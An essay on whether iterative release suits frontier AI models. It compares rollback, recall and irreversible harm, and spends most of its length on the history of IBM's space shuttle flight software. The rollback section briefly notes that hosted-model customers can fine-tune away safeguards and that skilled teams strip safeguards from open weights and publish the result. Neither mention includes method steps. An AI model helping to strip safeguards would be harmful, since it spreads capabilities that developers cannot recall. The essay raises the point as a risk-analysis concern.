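# Iterative release of frontier AI models: what the space shuttle software record shows when a release cannot be undone

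## Iteration, release and the different things rollback can mean

Iterative release means putting out an AI model in successive versions and using what people learn from each to build the next. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often defend the practice on safety grounds, because real users run into faults that a laboratory would miss and the next version can fix them. Software engineers have worked in a similar way since the 1950s. IBM built the space shuttle's flight software in 17 iterations, and the US Defense Department later wrote a preference for the method into its rules for buying systems.

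That older record only helps if the conditions that made the method work still hold. Iterative development depends on being able to correct each version, but a frontier model may reach people who will never give it back. Whether the method can still guide such a release depends largely on what "taking back" a model means, and people use the phrase for at least four different things.

### Iterations, increments and the waterfall

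Iterative development is easiest to understand by contrast with the main alternative, the "waterfall". A waterfall team writes down everything the system must do, then designs it, programs it and tests it. The team goes through each stage once and closes it with a document before starting the next.

An iteration is one pass through specifying, building and testing, and its results shape the next pass. An increment is a version that adds a defined part of the intended functions to the previous version. A release makes a version available to people outside the team that built it, whether testers, selected users or the public. Engineers often use these terms interchangeably, but a team can iterate for months without releasing anything, or deliver increments on schedule and learn nothing from them.

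*Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) is the standard history of the method, tracing it from quality control at Bell Labs in the 1930s to the "agile" methods of the 1990s. The projects it covers differed a good deal, but in its account they all sought to avoid a single pass through document-driven stages. NASA's Project Mercury ran iterations of half a day. The control system for the first US Trident submarine, more than a million lines of code, took four iterations of about six months each, after a large effort to specify the system in advance. A Navy helicopter system went through 45 iterations of a month each.

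Two of their examples bear directly on release. Winston Royce's 1970 paper, which many engineers cite as the origin of the waterfall, recommended building a novel system twice, so that the customer received the second version. For a 30-month project, Royce suggested a pilot of about 10 months. Under that scheme, most of the learning comes before anyone outside depends on the result. Five years later Basili and Joe Turner described "iterative enhancement", in which developers start with a simple version that meets some of the requirements, then add functions and change the design at every pass. They wanted developers to learn from building the system and, where possible, from people using it. They tested the method on a family of compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run), which the team developed over 20 months, studying each version from both the user's and the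 developer's side.

Larman and Basili's history is convincing evidence that iterative development is old, but much weaker evidence that it works. They state that they chose a chronology over a comparative analysis. They were also advocates. Basili had co-written one of the milestones in the story, Larman was publishing a manager's guide to iterative methods that same year, and their article closes with a call to "educate and promote". Most of the iterative projects they describe succeeded, while the failures they report are mainly from waterfall projects, including a review of military projects worth $37 billion, three quarters of which failed or were never used. Successes from one method and failures from the other don't provide the comparison group needed to judge whether iteration works better.

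The article's closest thing to a controlled comparison involves two projects, a Canadian air traffic control system and a logistics system in Singapore, that ran into trouble under the waterfall method and recovered after switching to iterations. But in both cases the developers making the second attempt could also learn from the first, which would have helped under any method. Larman and Basili also cite outside research, notably a 2001 study by Alan MacCormack that ranked an iterative life cycle first among the factors behind successful projects, but they give it only a few lines. The successful projects also varied so much in the length of their iterations and in how much they specified in advance that it is hard to tell which feature was responsible for their success.

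### Gilb's retreat

Tom Gilb, who had practised iterative development since the early 1960s, gave advice that is useful for thinking about AI. In his 1976 book *Software Metrics*, he wrote that a complex system is most likely to succeed if its builders proceed in small steps. Each step should have a clear measure of success and, in the words Larman and Basili quote in their history, "a 'retreat' possibility to a previous successful step upon failure".

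Small steps limit the damage a mistake can do, and measurement lets the team detect it. The ability to retreat lets the team learn from the mistake and continue from a state that worked. Without a retreat, small steps and good measurement still help, but the team cannot undo a failed step and can only hope that it was small enough.

Gilb's condition also contains an assumption that hardly needed stating in 1976. Retreat requires that the earlier version still exists and that returning to it puts things roughly back where they were. With a compiler, meeting the first requirement also meets the second. If the new compiler mistranslates a program, the programmer reinstalls the old one and translates the program again. When a system affects the world outside the organization that runs it, a team can restore a perfect copy of the earlier version in minutes and still leave most of those effects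 in place. Larman and Basili describe no project that had to return to an earlier version, so their history cannot show how well retreats worked.

The method gets its best information from real use, which also makes a release harder to undo. In a later statement of the method, *10 Evolutionary Project Management (Evo) principles*, Gilb (2002) dismissed "incremental delivery" as merely a series of tasks for building a system. Gilb favoured evolutionary delivery, which means giving real people something useful, measuring what it did for them and what it cost, and changing the plan accordingly. Customers often cannot name a requirement until they have a working product in front of them. On this view, a team that never lets anyone use its versions is hardly practising the method.

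Real use doesn't have to mean public use, though. Gilb counted colleagues among the "real stakeholders" and expected most early steps to go to a limited group, much like a field trial. In a weekly Hewlett-Packard schedule that Gilb reproduces, the developers release a version to users on Monday, hear from them during the week and build the next version on Friday. If a version turns out badly, the developers know who has it and are already talking to those people every week.

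User feedback does not automatically make a product safer. Gilb reports findings about Hewlett-Packard projects from a 2001 MIT master's thesis, in which early feedback was associated with greater customer satisfaction, but early market feedback was also associated with more bugs. This is thin evidence from one company, but it is a useful warning against equating learning from users with improving safety. Users are good at showing developers what they want, but they may not see harm to other people.

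### Who holds the weights

Whether a developer can withdraw an AI model after release depends first on who has its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a partner. Users reach it over the internet, through a chat application or an interface for their own programs, and the weights stay on those servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer scale, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their weights, training data and code. It notes that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the data and training code.

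The step on that scale that matters most for rollback is publishing the weights. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. It notes that many existing safety protocols assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Publishing the weights removes all of these abilities. The point is more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

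Open release makes both retreat and the clear measure that Gilb requires harder to achieve. Once people run a model on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and so may not learn that the step has failed. Open release does bring other feedback because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, it lets many more researchers study a model and look for its flaws. But when they find one, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, whereas a company that hosts its model can change it for everyone.

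So open release preserves much of the learning. A flaw that outsiders find in version 4 can still shape version 5, but the developer can no longer do anything about version 4 itself. People who argue for iterative release often treat being able to learn from a release as if it meant being able to correct it.

Hosting does not guarantee control either. Tse and colleagues mention that some hosts let customers train a model further on their own data, and that customers can use this to override its safeguards without holding the weights. If someone stole the weights, a hosted model would be in much the same position as an open one, even though nobody had decided to release them.

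### Four kinds of reversal

Database engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. They define a transaction as a set of changes that must either all take effect or all fail, such as taking money out of one account and putting it into another. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguishes "protected" actions, which the system can and must undo if the transaction fails, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. Changing a stored balance is a protected action. Gray's examples of real actions were operating cash dispensers and airplane wings.

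Before a system commits a transaction, it can abandon all of the transaction's actions, and none of their effects will be visible to other transactions. After it commits, it can correct a mistake only with a further, "compensating" transaction, as when an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. A well-designed system therefore holds back its real actions until it has finished checking everything else. Releasing an AI model is comparable to committing a transaction, and Gray's distinction helps to separate the different things people mean by reversing a release.

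Rollback proper, the mildest meaning, is when the developer puts an earlier version back into use on systems it controls. This is close to a protected action, because the developer has kept the old weights and can point its servers at them to give every user the old model again. Developers have done this with hosted models, and it is usually all a company can promise when it says it can reverse a release.

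Recall is harder because it means getting back or disabling copies that other people hold. Bengio and colleagues see no way to do this completely for open weights. Sites that host models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users but does little to stop anyone who has already saved a copy or knows where to find one. Altered copies make the problem worse. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without that skill to download.

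A developer might also want to stop a capability from spreading, but recalling every copy of the original model would not remove the capability from other models that had acquired it. The most obvious way for this to happen is distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can attempt it too.

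Harm that people have already done or suffered through the model belongs with Gray's real actions. Some of this harm can be compensated. For example, a company can refund a customer whom its model misled into a bad purchase, because money can replace lost money. A leaked medical record has no such remedy, and the second payment in Gray's example doesn't show what one would look like.

A developer can restore its own service without undoing a release, as an invented case shows. On Monday, the developer replaces version 3 of its model with version 4 in its online service and posts version 4's weights for download. By Thursday, it has learned that version 4 can break into a widely used system for hospital records, which version 3 could not do. On Friday, it puts version 3 back. The switch takes ten minutes and restores the service to exactly what it was the week before.

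By then some 6,000 people have downloaded version 4. The developer deletes its own posting, but the copies stay on their computers and on other websites. A rival company has spent the week collecting version 4's answers to computer security questions and is training its own model on them. Thieves have used version 4 to steal two hospitals' records and have put them up for sale. The developer has completed its rollback but has reversed nothing in the other three senses.

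If the developer had instead hosted version 4 without posting the weights, and nobody had stolen them, there would be no copies to recall and the thieves would lose their tool on Friday. But the rival would still have its collection of answers, and the hospital records would still be for sale.

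## How IBM built the shuttle flight software in 17 iterations

The space shuttle could not fly without its computers. In most aircraft of the 1970s, cables and linkages connected the pilot's stick and pedals to the machinery that moved the rudder and flaps. In the shuttle, the stick sent a signal to a computer, which moved the control surfaces. The computers also guided the shuttle into orbit, commanded its engines and monitored its fuel and life support. Most of these systems had no manual backup. IBM's Federal Systems Division wrote the main program, the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS), under a contract with NASA.

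During launch and landing, four computers ran identical copies of PASS, so the shuttle could keep flying if one broke down. But the copies didn't protect against an error in the program, which could affect all four computers at once, so NASA had a different company, Rockwell International, write a smaller backup program for a fifth computer.

According to *Iterative and Incremental Development*, IBM built PASS between 1977 and 1980 in 17 iterations over 31 months, or about eight weeks each. The article also describes an unrelated project, the compilers that Basili and Turner wrote about, which took 17 iterations over 20 months. Descriptions of the shuttle software as "17 iterations over 20 months" confuse the two projects.

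### Why a single pass would not work

The shuttle figures come from Madden and Rone (1984), in *Design, Development, Integration*. They described a program 30 times larger than the software for the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, with requirements that kept changing while IBM was writing it. Madden and Rone still regarded the waterfall as the "ideal" way to develop software, but the team realised early on that it could not follow it strictly. Instead, the team worked by "applying the ideal cycle to small elements of the overall software package" (quoted in Larman and Basili).

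Each iteration was a small waterfall for one part of the system, and the team could apply what it had learned to the next part. This method is more cautious than the one Gilb favoured, in which users help to discover what the product should be. IBM's engineers wanted a complete, stable specification as much as any waterfall team did, but they couldn't get one because the requirements kept changing.

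In *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history written for NASA, Tomayko (1988) counts more than 2,000 requirements changes between 1975 and the first orbital flight in April 1981. That averages about six a week, or nearly 50 during an iteration of average length. If the team had frozen its specification in 1975, its software would not have matched the shuttle NASA ended up building.

Some requirements had to change because the software would not fit in the computers' memory. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, the agency chose the shuttle's computers long before anyone had finished specifying the software, as it had on earlier programmes. Each computer's main memory held about 106,000 32-bit words, while PASS totalled about 500,000. IBM split the program into eight loads for different phases and tasks, which the computers read from tape as needed.

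The entire ascent program had to fit into memory so that the computers would not have to fetch code from tape during launch. Rockwell wrote the detailed requirements, IBM coded them exactly as written, and the first attempts came to about 140,000 words. By 1978, IBM had cut the program to 116,000. NASA headquarters demanded 80,000, but the smallest version IBM achieved was 98,840, which it reached by moving less urgent functions to later phases of the flight. Building the program showed, before any flight, that its requirements were excessive.

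The cost of the software rose from an initial estimate of $20 million to about $200 million. Tomayko attributes the increase to changing requirements. That is plausible, although an estimate made before anyone knew what the software would have to do might have been far too low under any method. Either way, the shuttle is poor evidence that iterative development is cheap. The method did give NASA a series of working versions while the plans for the vehicle were still changing.

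To make that possible, IBM and NASA had to design the software for change. Carlow explains in *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System* that earlier flight programs ran each task at a fixed point in a repeating loop. This made their behaviour easy to repeat in a test, but a task that grew could overrun its slot and disturb the others. The shuttle software's operating system instead ran the most urgent task first. IBM also separated functions such as guidance from the code that handled outside equipment and synchronised the computers, so that it could change one without rewriting the other.

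Rockwell argued against the priority system from 1973 to 1975, convinced it would never work. Many managers also opposed writing the software in HAL/S because they expected it to run too slowly. HAL/S was a new language, easier to read and modify than the machine-level code they were used to. Richard Parten, the first chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, had IBM's best machine-level programmers pit their code against HAL/S on a set of test programs. HAL/S was roughly 10% to 15% slower, which was close enough to quiet most objections. Parten later said that with all the changes, the team would still have been trying to get off the ground if it had used machine-level code.

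### One iteration, step by step

An iteration started from requirements at three levels of detail. NASA engineers wrote Level A, which described the whole system, including its operating system, application programs, keyboards and displays. They also wrote Level B, which specified when each function ran and what data it needed. Rockwell wrote Level C, which was closer to a design, and had to be able to trace every item in it back to Level B.

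For main engine throttling, for example, Level A would place the function within the ascent software, and Level B would specify when it ran and which measurements it used. Level C would name the module that performed it and specify the calculations and the units of every input and output. One IBM engineer complained that Rockwell went "way too far" in these documents and told IBM how to do its job. According to Tomayko, managers at both IBM and NASA suspected that Rockwell had made the documents so precise on purpose because it was unhappy at losing the software contract.

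The detail was still useful, because it gave IBM something definite to code. IBM started with the most mature requirements, which gave the others more time to settle. This order was sensible, but it meant that the least understood parts of the system came late, when fewer iterations were left to correct them.

Programmers then wrote the code, and they, their colleagues and a separate verification team read through it for errors in its logic before running it. Tomayko reports that these inspections produced more than half of all discrepancy reports, the formal records of cases where the software failed to meet its requirements. The proportion was similar in the Apollo programme.

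The developers tested each module on its own, then in larger groups. IBM worked from the top down, starting with the program's control structure and adding functions to it. Harlan Mills, an influential engineer in the same division, had recommended this approach because it gave a team an intermediate system to check at every step. In 1977, the year the PASS iterations began, the division told its engineers to integrate all their components at the end of each iteration, a practice it adopted from its Trident submarine project. Engineers would then find a mismatch between two modules within weeks, whereas a waterfall team might not find it until the end of the project.

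After assembling a complete load and reviewing it as a unit, the developers handed it to a verification team that reported to a different manager. IBM manager Tony Macina told Spector and Gifford (*The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, 1984) that the verifiers were to assume "that the system was totally untested", so they did not count the developers' own tests. They wrote down each test's exact inputs and expected outputs, including what should appear on the crew's screens. They could freeze the program mid-run on the real flight computers and examine its memory. The software for the first flight had to pass 1,020 of these tests.

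The verifiers could also challenge the requirements if following them made the software unworkable. This mattered because a program can meet every requirement and still do the wrong thing. The verifiers were independent of the developers' management but worked for the same company, and Macina said they learned from the developers and took part in their work. He remembered the verification group as almost as large as the development group, while Tomayko puts it at just under half the size, with 35% of the software budget. The two may be describing different years, but by either account IBM spent heavily on verification.

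After the verifiers passed a load, IBM delivered it to NASA, which controlled any further changes. Testing continued after delivery. *Development and Implementation of the Verification Process for the Shuttle Avionics System*, by Smith, Fouts and Mesmer, describes a separate effort by NASA and Rockwell to show that the software and the equipment it controlled were ready to fly together.

People who used a release could file a discrepancy report if the software did not meet the requirements, or a change request if they thought the requirements should be different. Astronauts, flight trainers, programmers and managers could all submit change requests, and in 1981 NASA and IBM were processing about 20 a week. A NASA board decided which to accept. Its first chairman, Howard Tindall, also ran the directorate responsible for data systems. Tomayko considers this a mistake because of the conflict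 of interest, and the board later moved to the shuttle programme office.

Not every discrepancy report led to a correction. NASA could waive a problem that turned up too close to a flight or would cost too much to fix, provided that it posed no immediate danger to the crew. Astronauts then had to know about the fault and work around it. As Parten put it, "We are dependent on smart pilots."

IBM's people disagreed about how smoothly this went. Carlow wrote that the team had handled numerous changes in a controlled and timely way. Macina recalled building software and then rushing to add late changes, knowing the team would have to find any resulting problems in later tests. Carlow was arguing for a well-planned architecture in 1980 and 1981, around the time of the first flight. Macina was looking back a few years later and had less reason to make the process sound tidy. I expect both accounts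 contain some truth, because good architecture makes late changes easier but doesn't make them safe.

Testing time was also short. Orr (2015), who tested parts of PASS before the first flight, describes the constraints in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. The team could run three single-computer tests at once but only one three-computer test, even though keeping several computers in step was among the hardest things the software had to do. One of Orr's tests, a calibration of the sensors that track the shuttle's motion, took 18 hours. Orr had three hours of machine time each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks, almost as long as an average iteration.

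### Who received the releases

Orr lists the recipients of these versions as a laboratory that tested the avionics (the shuttle's electronic systems) as a whole, the simulators in which astronauts trained, other laboratories, the teams checking out the vehicle, and the ground crews preparing it at Kennedy Space Center. These were real releases, because every recipient was outside the team that wrote the software. But the recipients all belonged to the shuttle programme, and none of them took the software into orbit before April 1981.

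Orr counts 16 major releases before the first shuttle flight, one fewer than the number of iterations. No source reconciles the two figures, but an iteration need not end in a major release. Orr's count fits the records that Simmons, Marchbanks and Quick examined for NASA in *The Analysis of the Statistical and Historical Information Gathered During the Development* (1982). Those records list the software for the second flight under releases 17 and 18, which would leave 16 for the first. The release labels also suggest how the system grew. Some releases are named after parts of the system or phases of flight, such as system software and entry into the atmosphere. Others are numbered updates for the first flight, the fifth of which became the flight version.

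IBM sent early releases to the simulators before the verifiers had finished checking them because, according to Tomayko, the simulators needed the flight software just to turn on. During that period, most discrepancy reports came from the sites using the software. Later, most came from the facility where IBM developed and tested it. IBM may have become better at catching errors before delivery, but it had also stopped sending out barely checked software, which would have produced the same shift even if its testers had not improved.

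Across the 16 releases, NASA and IBM judged 2,764 discrepancy reports to be real errors in PASS, an average of more than 170 per release. This is good evidence that the releases and the testing around them exposed many faults, but it is less useful for estimating how many remained. Some faults did survive into the flights. The count also covers only failures to meet the written requirements, so it would leave out a bad requirement that IBM had implemented perfectly.

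Most of the errors would not have killed anyone. The programme did not record their severity before the first flight, so Orr estimated the number of potentially fatal ones from later data. A 1986 analysis found that about one in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software could have caused the loss of the crew and vehicle. Applying that rate to all 2,764 errors gives a rough estimate of 55. This may be too high, because many of the errors were in other parts of the software. But Orr thinks dangerous errors were probably more common in the early releases, which would make the estimate too low. Even if the true number was half that, the team removed dozens of potentially fatal errors before the first flight.

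It could do so at little risk because of where the software ran. If a release failed in a simulator, the astronauts lost a training session, and the operators could load an older version or wait for a corrected one. NASA knew which sites had each release and controlled the changes to it. This comes close to the retreat Gilb wanted, at least for the laboratories and simulators. Vehicle checkout was riskier because the software ran on real equipment that a wrong command might damage.

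Tomayko notes that both IBM and NASA knew they could never fully certify the software, because signals from the crew and equipment could arrive in too many combinations and at too many moments. Simulators were also limited by what their builders knew about flight. If the builders had misunderstood how the shuttle would behave in the air, the software could pass every simulated flight and still fail in a real one.

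### From gliding to orbit

NASA did try some of the software in the air first. IBM's first task was to write software for the approach and landing tests, in which a Boeing 747 carried a shuttle orbiter up. Macina recalled about ten flights. On some the orbiter stayed attached, and on others it separated at about 20,000 feet and glided to a landing. Macina dated the flights to 1975 and 1976, but NASA flew them in 1977, the year IBM began the 17 iterations for the orbital software.

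These flights needed only the operating system and a small part of the software for returning from orbit. This was a useful place to start because it included IBM's first attempt to make a set of redundant computers work in step, which Macina considered probably the hardest development task of all. During this period the team also set up its separate verification group and got its first practice at dealing with changing requirements. An error could still have killed the pilots, but the orbiter did not have to survive a launch or re-entry, and each glide lasted only minutes.

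IBM had divided the programming into 17 small steps, but the shuttle's next flight went straight from gliding to orbit. PASS had to manage a launch, more than two days in orbit and a return through the atmosphere, and most of the software for this had never flown. NASA could not fly it first without a crew, because the software left several critical functions to the astronauts, so John Young and Robert Crippen were on board when the shuttle lifted off on 12 April 1981.

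## What happened when the shuttle software flew

Young and Crippen had expected to leave two days earlier. On Friday 10 April, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup program in the fifth computer but could not get it to synchronise with PASS in the other four. NASA called off the launch. That night engineers turned the computers off and on again, which cleared the problem, and on Sunday the shuttle flew with the same software.

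Once the solid rocket boosters lit, nobody could call the shuttle back, and the crew had to get home with the software on board. Before then, NASA could always postpone the launch, and over the years it relied on this more than on any of the emergency measures it had prepared for use in flight.

### How a repair stopped the first launch

In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), Garman traced the problem to two small changes in PASS, one of them a repair. Garman was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, and the paper came out six months after the flight.

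PASS ran its regular tasks in short cycles. When technicians switched on the first computer, the program had to choose a moment for the cycles to begin, slightly in the future and in step with the shuttle's telemetry (the measurements it sends to the ground). To calculate that moment, it needed the current time. Each of the four computers used the start time of the next task in its queue, which was identical in all four and never far in the future. They did not read their own clocks because tiny differences between the clocks might put them in different cycles. The first computer to start had no tasks yet, so PASS let it read its clock if the queue was empty.

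In 1978, by IBM's dating, programmers changed the routine that prepared the computers' data connections. The new routine included a 50-millisecond delay, which put an entry in the queue before PASS calculated its start time. PASS then used that entry, which lay slightly in the future, as the current time. The error was too small to matter. But other parts of the software used the same routine, and the length of its delay meant that it could overload a computer during critical flight control. In 1979 programmers fixed this by lengthening the delay to 80 milliseconds. (Garman puts both changes about a year later.)

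With the longer delay, the time PASS used was far enough ahead that its calculated start time could appear to have already passed. This happened if the first computer started during a particular 15 milliseconds of any second, a chance of about 1 in 67. The operating system then postponed the start by one cycle, as it did for any task that had missed its time, and almost everything in PASS ran one cycle late.

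A few tasks did not depend on that start time. One, which collected commands that Mission Control had radioed up, stayed on the correct schedule, one cycle ahead of everything else. The backup program kept track of the flight by monitoring the data that PASS requested from the shuttle's equipment. Rockwell had programmed the backup to protect itself from a failing PASS by ignoring any connection on which requests came at unexpected times, so it ignored two of the four groups of critical sensors. PASS had run for about 30 hours without visible trouble, so at first everyone suspected the backup.

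Testers had little chance of finding this fault. At odds of 1 in 67, a team would need about 200 starts from scratch for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Most simulations skipped the start and resumed from a saved point, because starting the computers took a long time. The fault also depended on the exact timing of the telemetry equipment, which most simulators did not reproduce. After the scrub, according to the engineers Spector and Gifford interviewed, NASA's avionics laboratory spent eight hours switching computers on and off before the fault appeared on the 75th run. Garman thought one laboratory had probably seen the fault about four months before the flight. A tester who tried again would have found nothing wrong and could easily have blamed the laboratory's equipment.

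NASA launched the shuttle before anyone knew the full cause of the fault. By Friday afternoon the engineers had established that the fault could arise only when the first computer started up. If the timing was right then, it would stay right for the whole flight, and they could check the timing by starting the backup computer. An IBM analyst worked out the rest of the cause on Sunday, with the shuttle already in orbit. I think the decision to launch was sensible, because the engineers had good evidence that the fault could not appear in flight.

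Neither change had looked dangerous. Garman doubted that any analysis tool of the time could have connected a constant in one routine with the choice of a start time in another. The 1979 change removed a risk to flight control, but it also turned a harmless mistake into one that stopped a launch. Developers make incremental changes partly to remove errors, but any such change can introduce new ones.

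Changes to the shuttle software repeatedly introduced new errors. In 1982 programmers turned a fixed limit into one that NASA could adjust for each mission, a change Orr calls "ultra simple". Nobody converted the units, so the software contained 1.61 where it needed 0.05, and during an emergency fuel dump thrusters would have kept firing when they should have stopped. IBM had inspected the change but not tested it, and a crew found the error in a training simulator. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, two increments of safety changes introduced three potentially fatal errors, all of which the programme caught before they flew. Even after nearly three decades of practice, NASA (2009) described a repair that had inserted one item into a shared block of data, which shifted everything after it and cut off three commands.

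Garman did not treat the 1981 fault as an argument against iteration, but asked researchers for better ways to modify software reliably.

### Ways back during a flight

The crew's main fallback was the backup program, which could take the shuttle to orbit or back to a runway but do little else. A button on each pilot's hand controller disconnected PASS and put the backup in control. NASA left the decision to switch entirely to the astronauts. Designers had considered an automatic switch in an early plan for the computers, but dropped it because a software fault could trigger it by mistake.

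The astronauts would have had to decide quickly whether to switch to the backup software. IBM's engineers told Spector and Gifford that if PASS stopped sending commands, switching after more than about 10 seconds would be pointless. In the worst case, with the engines swung hard to one side near the point of greatest air pressure, the crew would have had 0.4 seconds. Garman explained that because the crew could not switch back, they would normally stay with PASS if the two programs fell out of step while PASS was still flying the shuttle.

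Switching to the backup software also could not reverse what PASS had already done to the vehicle. Orr describes a fault, present from the first flight until 1986, that during an emergency could have fired the steering thrusters with no fuel reaching them, and the backup could not have restored their fuel supply.

The people who built the system disagreed about whether the backup made it safer. IBM had to make PASS more predictable so that the backup could follow it, and did so late in a difficult stage of development. It did not convert every task to the new timing, which was one of the causes of the April scrub. Garman told Tomayko that "we probably did more damage to the system as a whole" by adding the backup, partly because PASS's developers no longer had sole responsibility for the crew's survival. But Garman also wrote in his paper that almost everyone on the PASS side felt more comfortable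 with the backup there.

Mike Mullane, who flew on the shuttle, noted in Amazing Stories (2015) that no one pressed the button to switch to the backup software on any of the 135 missions. That is a good sign for PASS, the primary flight software, but it leaves no evidence of how well the backup would have worked in a real emergency.

On its first two or three flights, the shuttle also carried a sixth computer, loaded with the software for returning to Earth. Engineers called it an "entry-in-a-suitcase". If the other computers failed in orbit, the crew could plug it in, connect its cooling and fly home. NASA later stopped carrying it to save weight. The spare offered much better protection against broken computers than against software errors, because it held the same program as the computers it would replace.

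Astronauts and ground controllers could also change the contents of a computer's memory during a flight. The crew had to type the new values by hand, up to six words at a time, on a display that was not available during ascent or descent. IBM resisted the idea at first, and Macina joked to Spector and Gifford that the screen should warn users, "your warranty is void". NASA used the feature for minor changes, once to reset an overflowing counter of thruster firings.

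### Errors that flew

The backup's first serious test came in a simulator. In September 1981 a fuel spill knocked tiles off the shuttle and delayed its second flight, so the crew went back to Houston for more training. On 30 September they were practising an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out when the four PASS computers froze. The crew switched to the backup, which worked.

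The first flight had carried the same fault. PASS had called one of its modules a second time before the first call had finished. A counter still held its old value, which the code had no instruction for, so the program jumped into unrelated code and entered an endless loop. Orr puts the chance of this happening on a flight at less than 1 in 240, because the third engine had to fail about one second after engine two. NASA had not knowingly accepted this risk.

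Three recent graduates at IBM studied this fault and several similar ones, and within about a week and a half they wrote seven questions for reviewers to ask about any module that needed more than one pass to finish its work. To test the questions, IBM gave programmers a mix of sound and faulty modules. The programmers found every known fault and raised a few false alarms. The whole organisation then used the questions to search PASS and found 17 more real errors. One of these could have disabled safety checks on the solid rocket boosters during ascent, and IBM patched it before the second flight.

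In March 1986 IBM found another fault of this kind that the search had missed, the one that could leave the thrusters without fuel. Reviewers had apparently looked at the variable responsible in 1981 but dismissed it because the requirements were confusing. The method was sound, but it depended on its users knowing which situations could really occur.

The closest call that Orr described came in 1984, on mission STS-41D. The software sent an "arm" command followed by a "fire" command to the equipment that released the boosters and fuel tank. Changes since the first flight had gradually altered the software's timing, creating a 1 in 6 chance of an extra delay between the two commands. IBM raised the issue on 23 July, when engineers still believed the equipment could tolerate the delay. A hardware test on 27 August showed that it could not. The launch was only hours away, and NASA postponed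 it by two days while programmers wrote and tested a patch.

But the shuttle had already come close to flying with the same error. On 26 June it was on the pad with all three main engines running when the launch stopped six seconds before lift-off. Nobody yet knew about the timing problem, so the crew were protected by luck rather than by the programme's ability to delay a flight, which protected them in August.

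Orr counts 17 potentially fatal coding errors that IBM either left in the software before the first flight or released after it. Crews flew exposed to six of them. Ground tests and code reviews, rather than flights, uncovered all 17. This bears directly on the claim that developers learn about safety by releasing a product. The most dangerous errors needed rare combinations of events, such as two engines failing a second apart. A few dozen flights were unlikely to produce these combinations, but testers could create them deliberately.

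Flying helped the programme correct its assumptions about the vehicle and build tests that more closely resembled real failures. On the first flight, the ascent settings would have left the shuttle unable to return to its launch site if an engine had failed. Engineers discovered this when they analysed data afterwards, and they changed the settings. During the first free glide, in 1977, a cracked solder joint caused one computer to send a mixture of good and bad data before it failed. IBM turned the incident into a standard test for later software, called "Free-Flight One".

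When Challenger broke apart in January 1986, PASS still contained more than 300 errors that the team would discover over the next 25 years. Software did not cause the accident, as the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) notes, but NASA used the long pause in flights to search for problems and found five more potentially fatal errors in software that had already flown. Most of the 300 were much less serious, but they show how many errors could remain after years of testing and 24 successful missions.

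### One increment a year

Once the shuttle was in regular service, NASA updated PASS through "operational increments", which added functions, corrected errors or adapted the software to new equipment. NASA released about one a year, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). Each took up to 28 months to develop, so work on several overlapped. Between 1983 and 1991, the smallest increment changed 1,100 of about 400,000 lines of code, and the largest changed 32,000.

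IBM could not repeat all of its original tests for each new version. About 50 people had spent two years testing the guidance, navigation and control software for the first flight, and a typical test case took one person two weeks to build. Jack Clemons, who ran both development and verification, told Spector and Gifford that IBM used a "delta" approach. A tool compared the new code with the old, an analyst matched every difference to an authorised change, and the team tested the changes and the code around them. The second flight might need 200 new tests and 200 old ones, compared with roughly 1,000 for the first.

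This was a reasonable way to economize, but the fault that scrubbed the 1981 launch had connected two pieces of code that nobody thought were related. IBM reduced the danger by also simulating whole missions before each flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, still warned NASA against cutting its expensive tests, because even a small change to one part of a program could subtly affect another.

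The design made such effects hard to rule out. IBM had expected tasks to share 50 to 100 variables, but they eventually shared thousands. If one task read a variable while another was changing it, the four computers could end up with different values and fall out of step. Protecting every variable would have slowed the computers too much, so programmers recorded an "alibi" for each unprotected one, explaining why a conflict could not occur. Any later change could invalidate an alibi. Checking the alibis took many person-years over the first five flights, and the team still missed a conflict that put the computers out of step 13 hours before the fifth launch. Engineers worked overnight to show that the conflict could not happen during ascent or entry, and the flight went ahead.

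All this checking made the process slow. Tomayko reports that a new requirement took an average of two years to reach the field. After IBM delivered an increment, six to nine months usually passed before it flew, while NASA tested the software with the real flight equipment and trained crews on it. Even so, an IBM employee found an error in the HAL/S compiler just days before the seventh flight, and the team had to check more than 200 modules. That flight also carried over 200 pages describing known software exceptions.

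Sometimes the safest choice was to leave the software unchanged. Two astronauts using the same display at once could put the computers out of step, and NASA wanted to prevent this. IBM argued that redesigning the display software was riskier than relying on the crew to coordinate, and NASA agreed. Clemons said the team had also resisted every change to the operating system.

By the early 1990s NASA thought the process was mature enough to do without Intermetrics, a separate contractor that had been checking the software since 1988. Dropping its team of 24 would have saved $3.2 million a year, from a software budget of well over $100 million. The National Research Council's committee objected, citing the continual upgrades and the size of the changes, and NASA kept the contractor. The committee considered the software very high quality but did not think this was a reason to stop checking new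 versions.

### What 135 flights can prove

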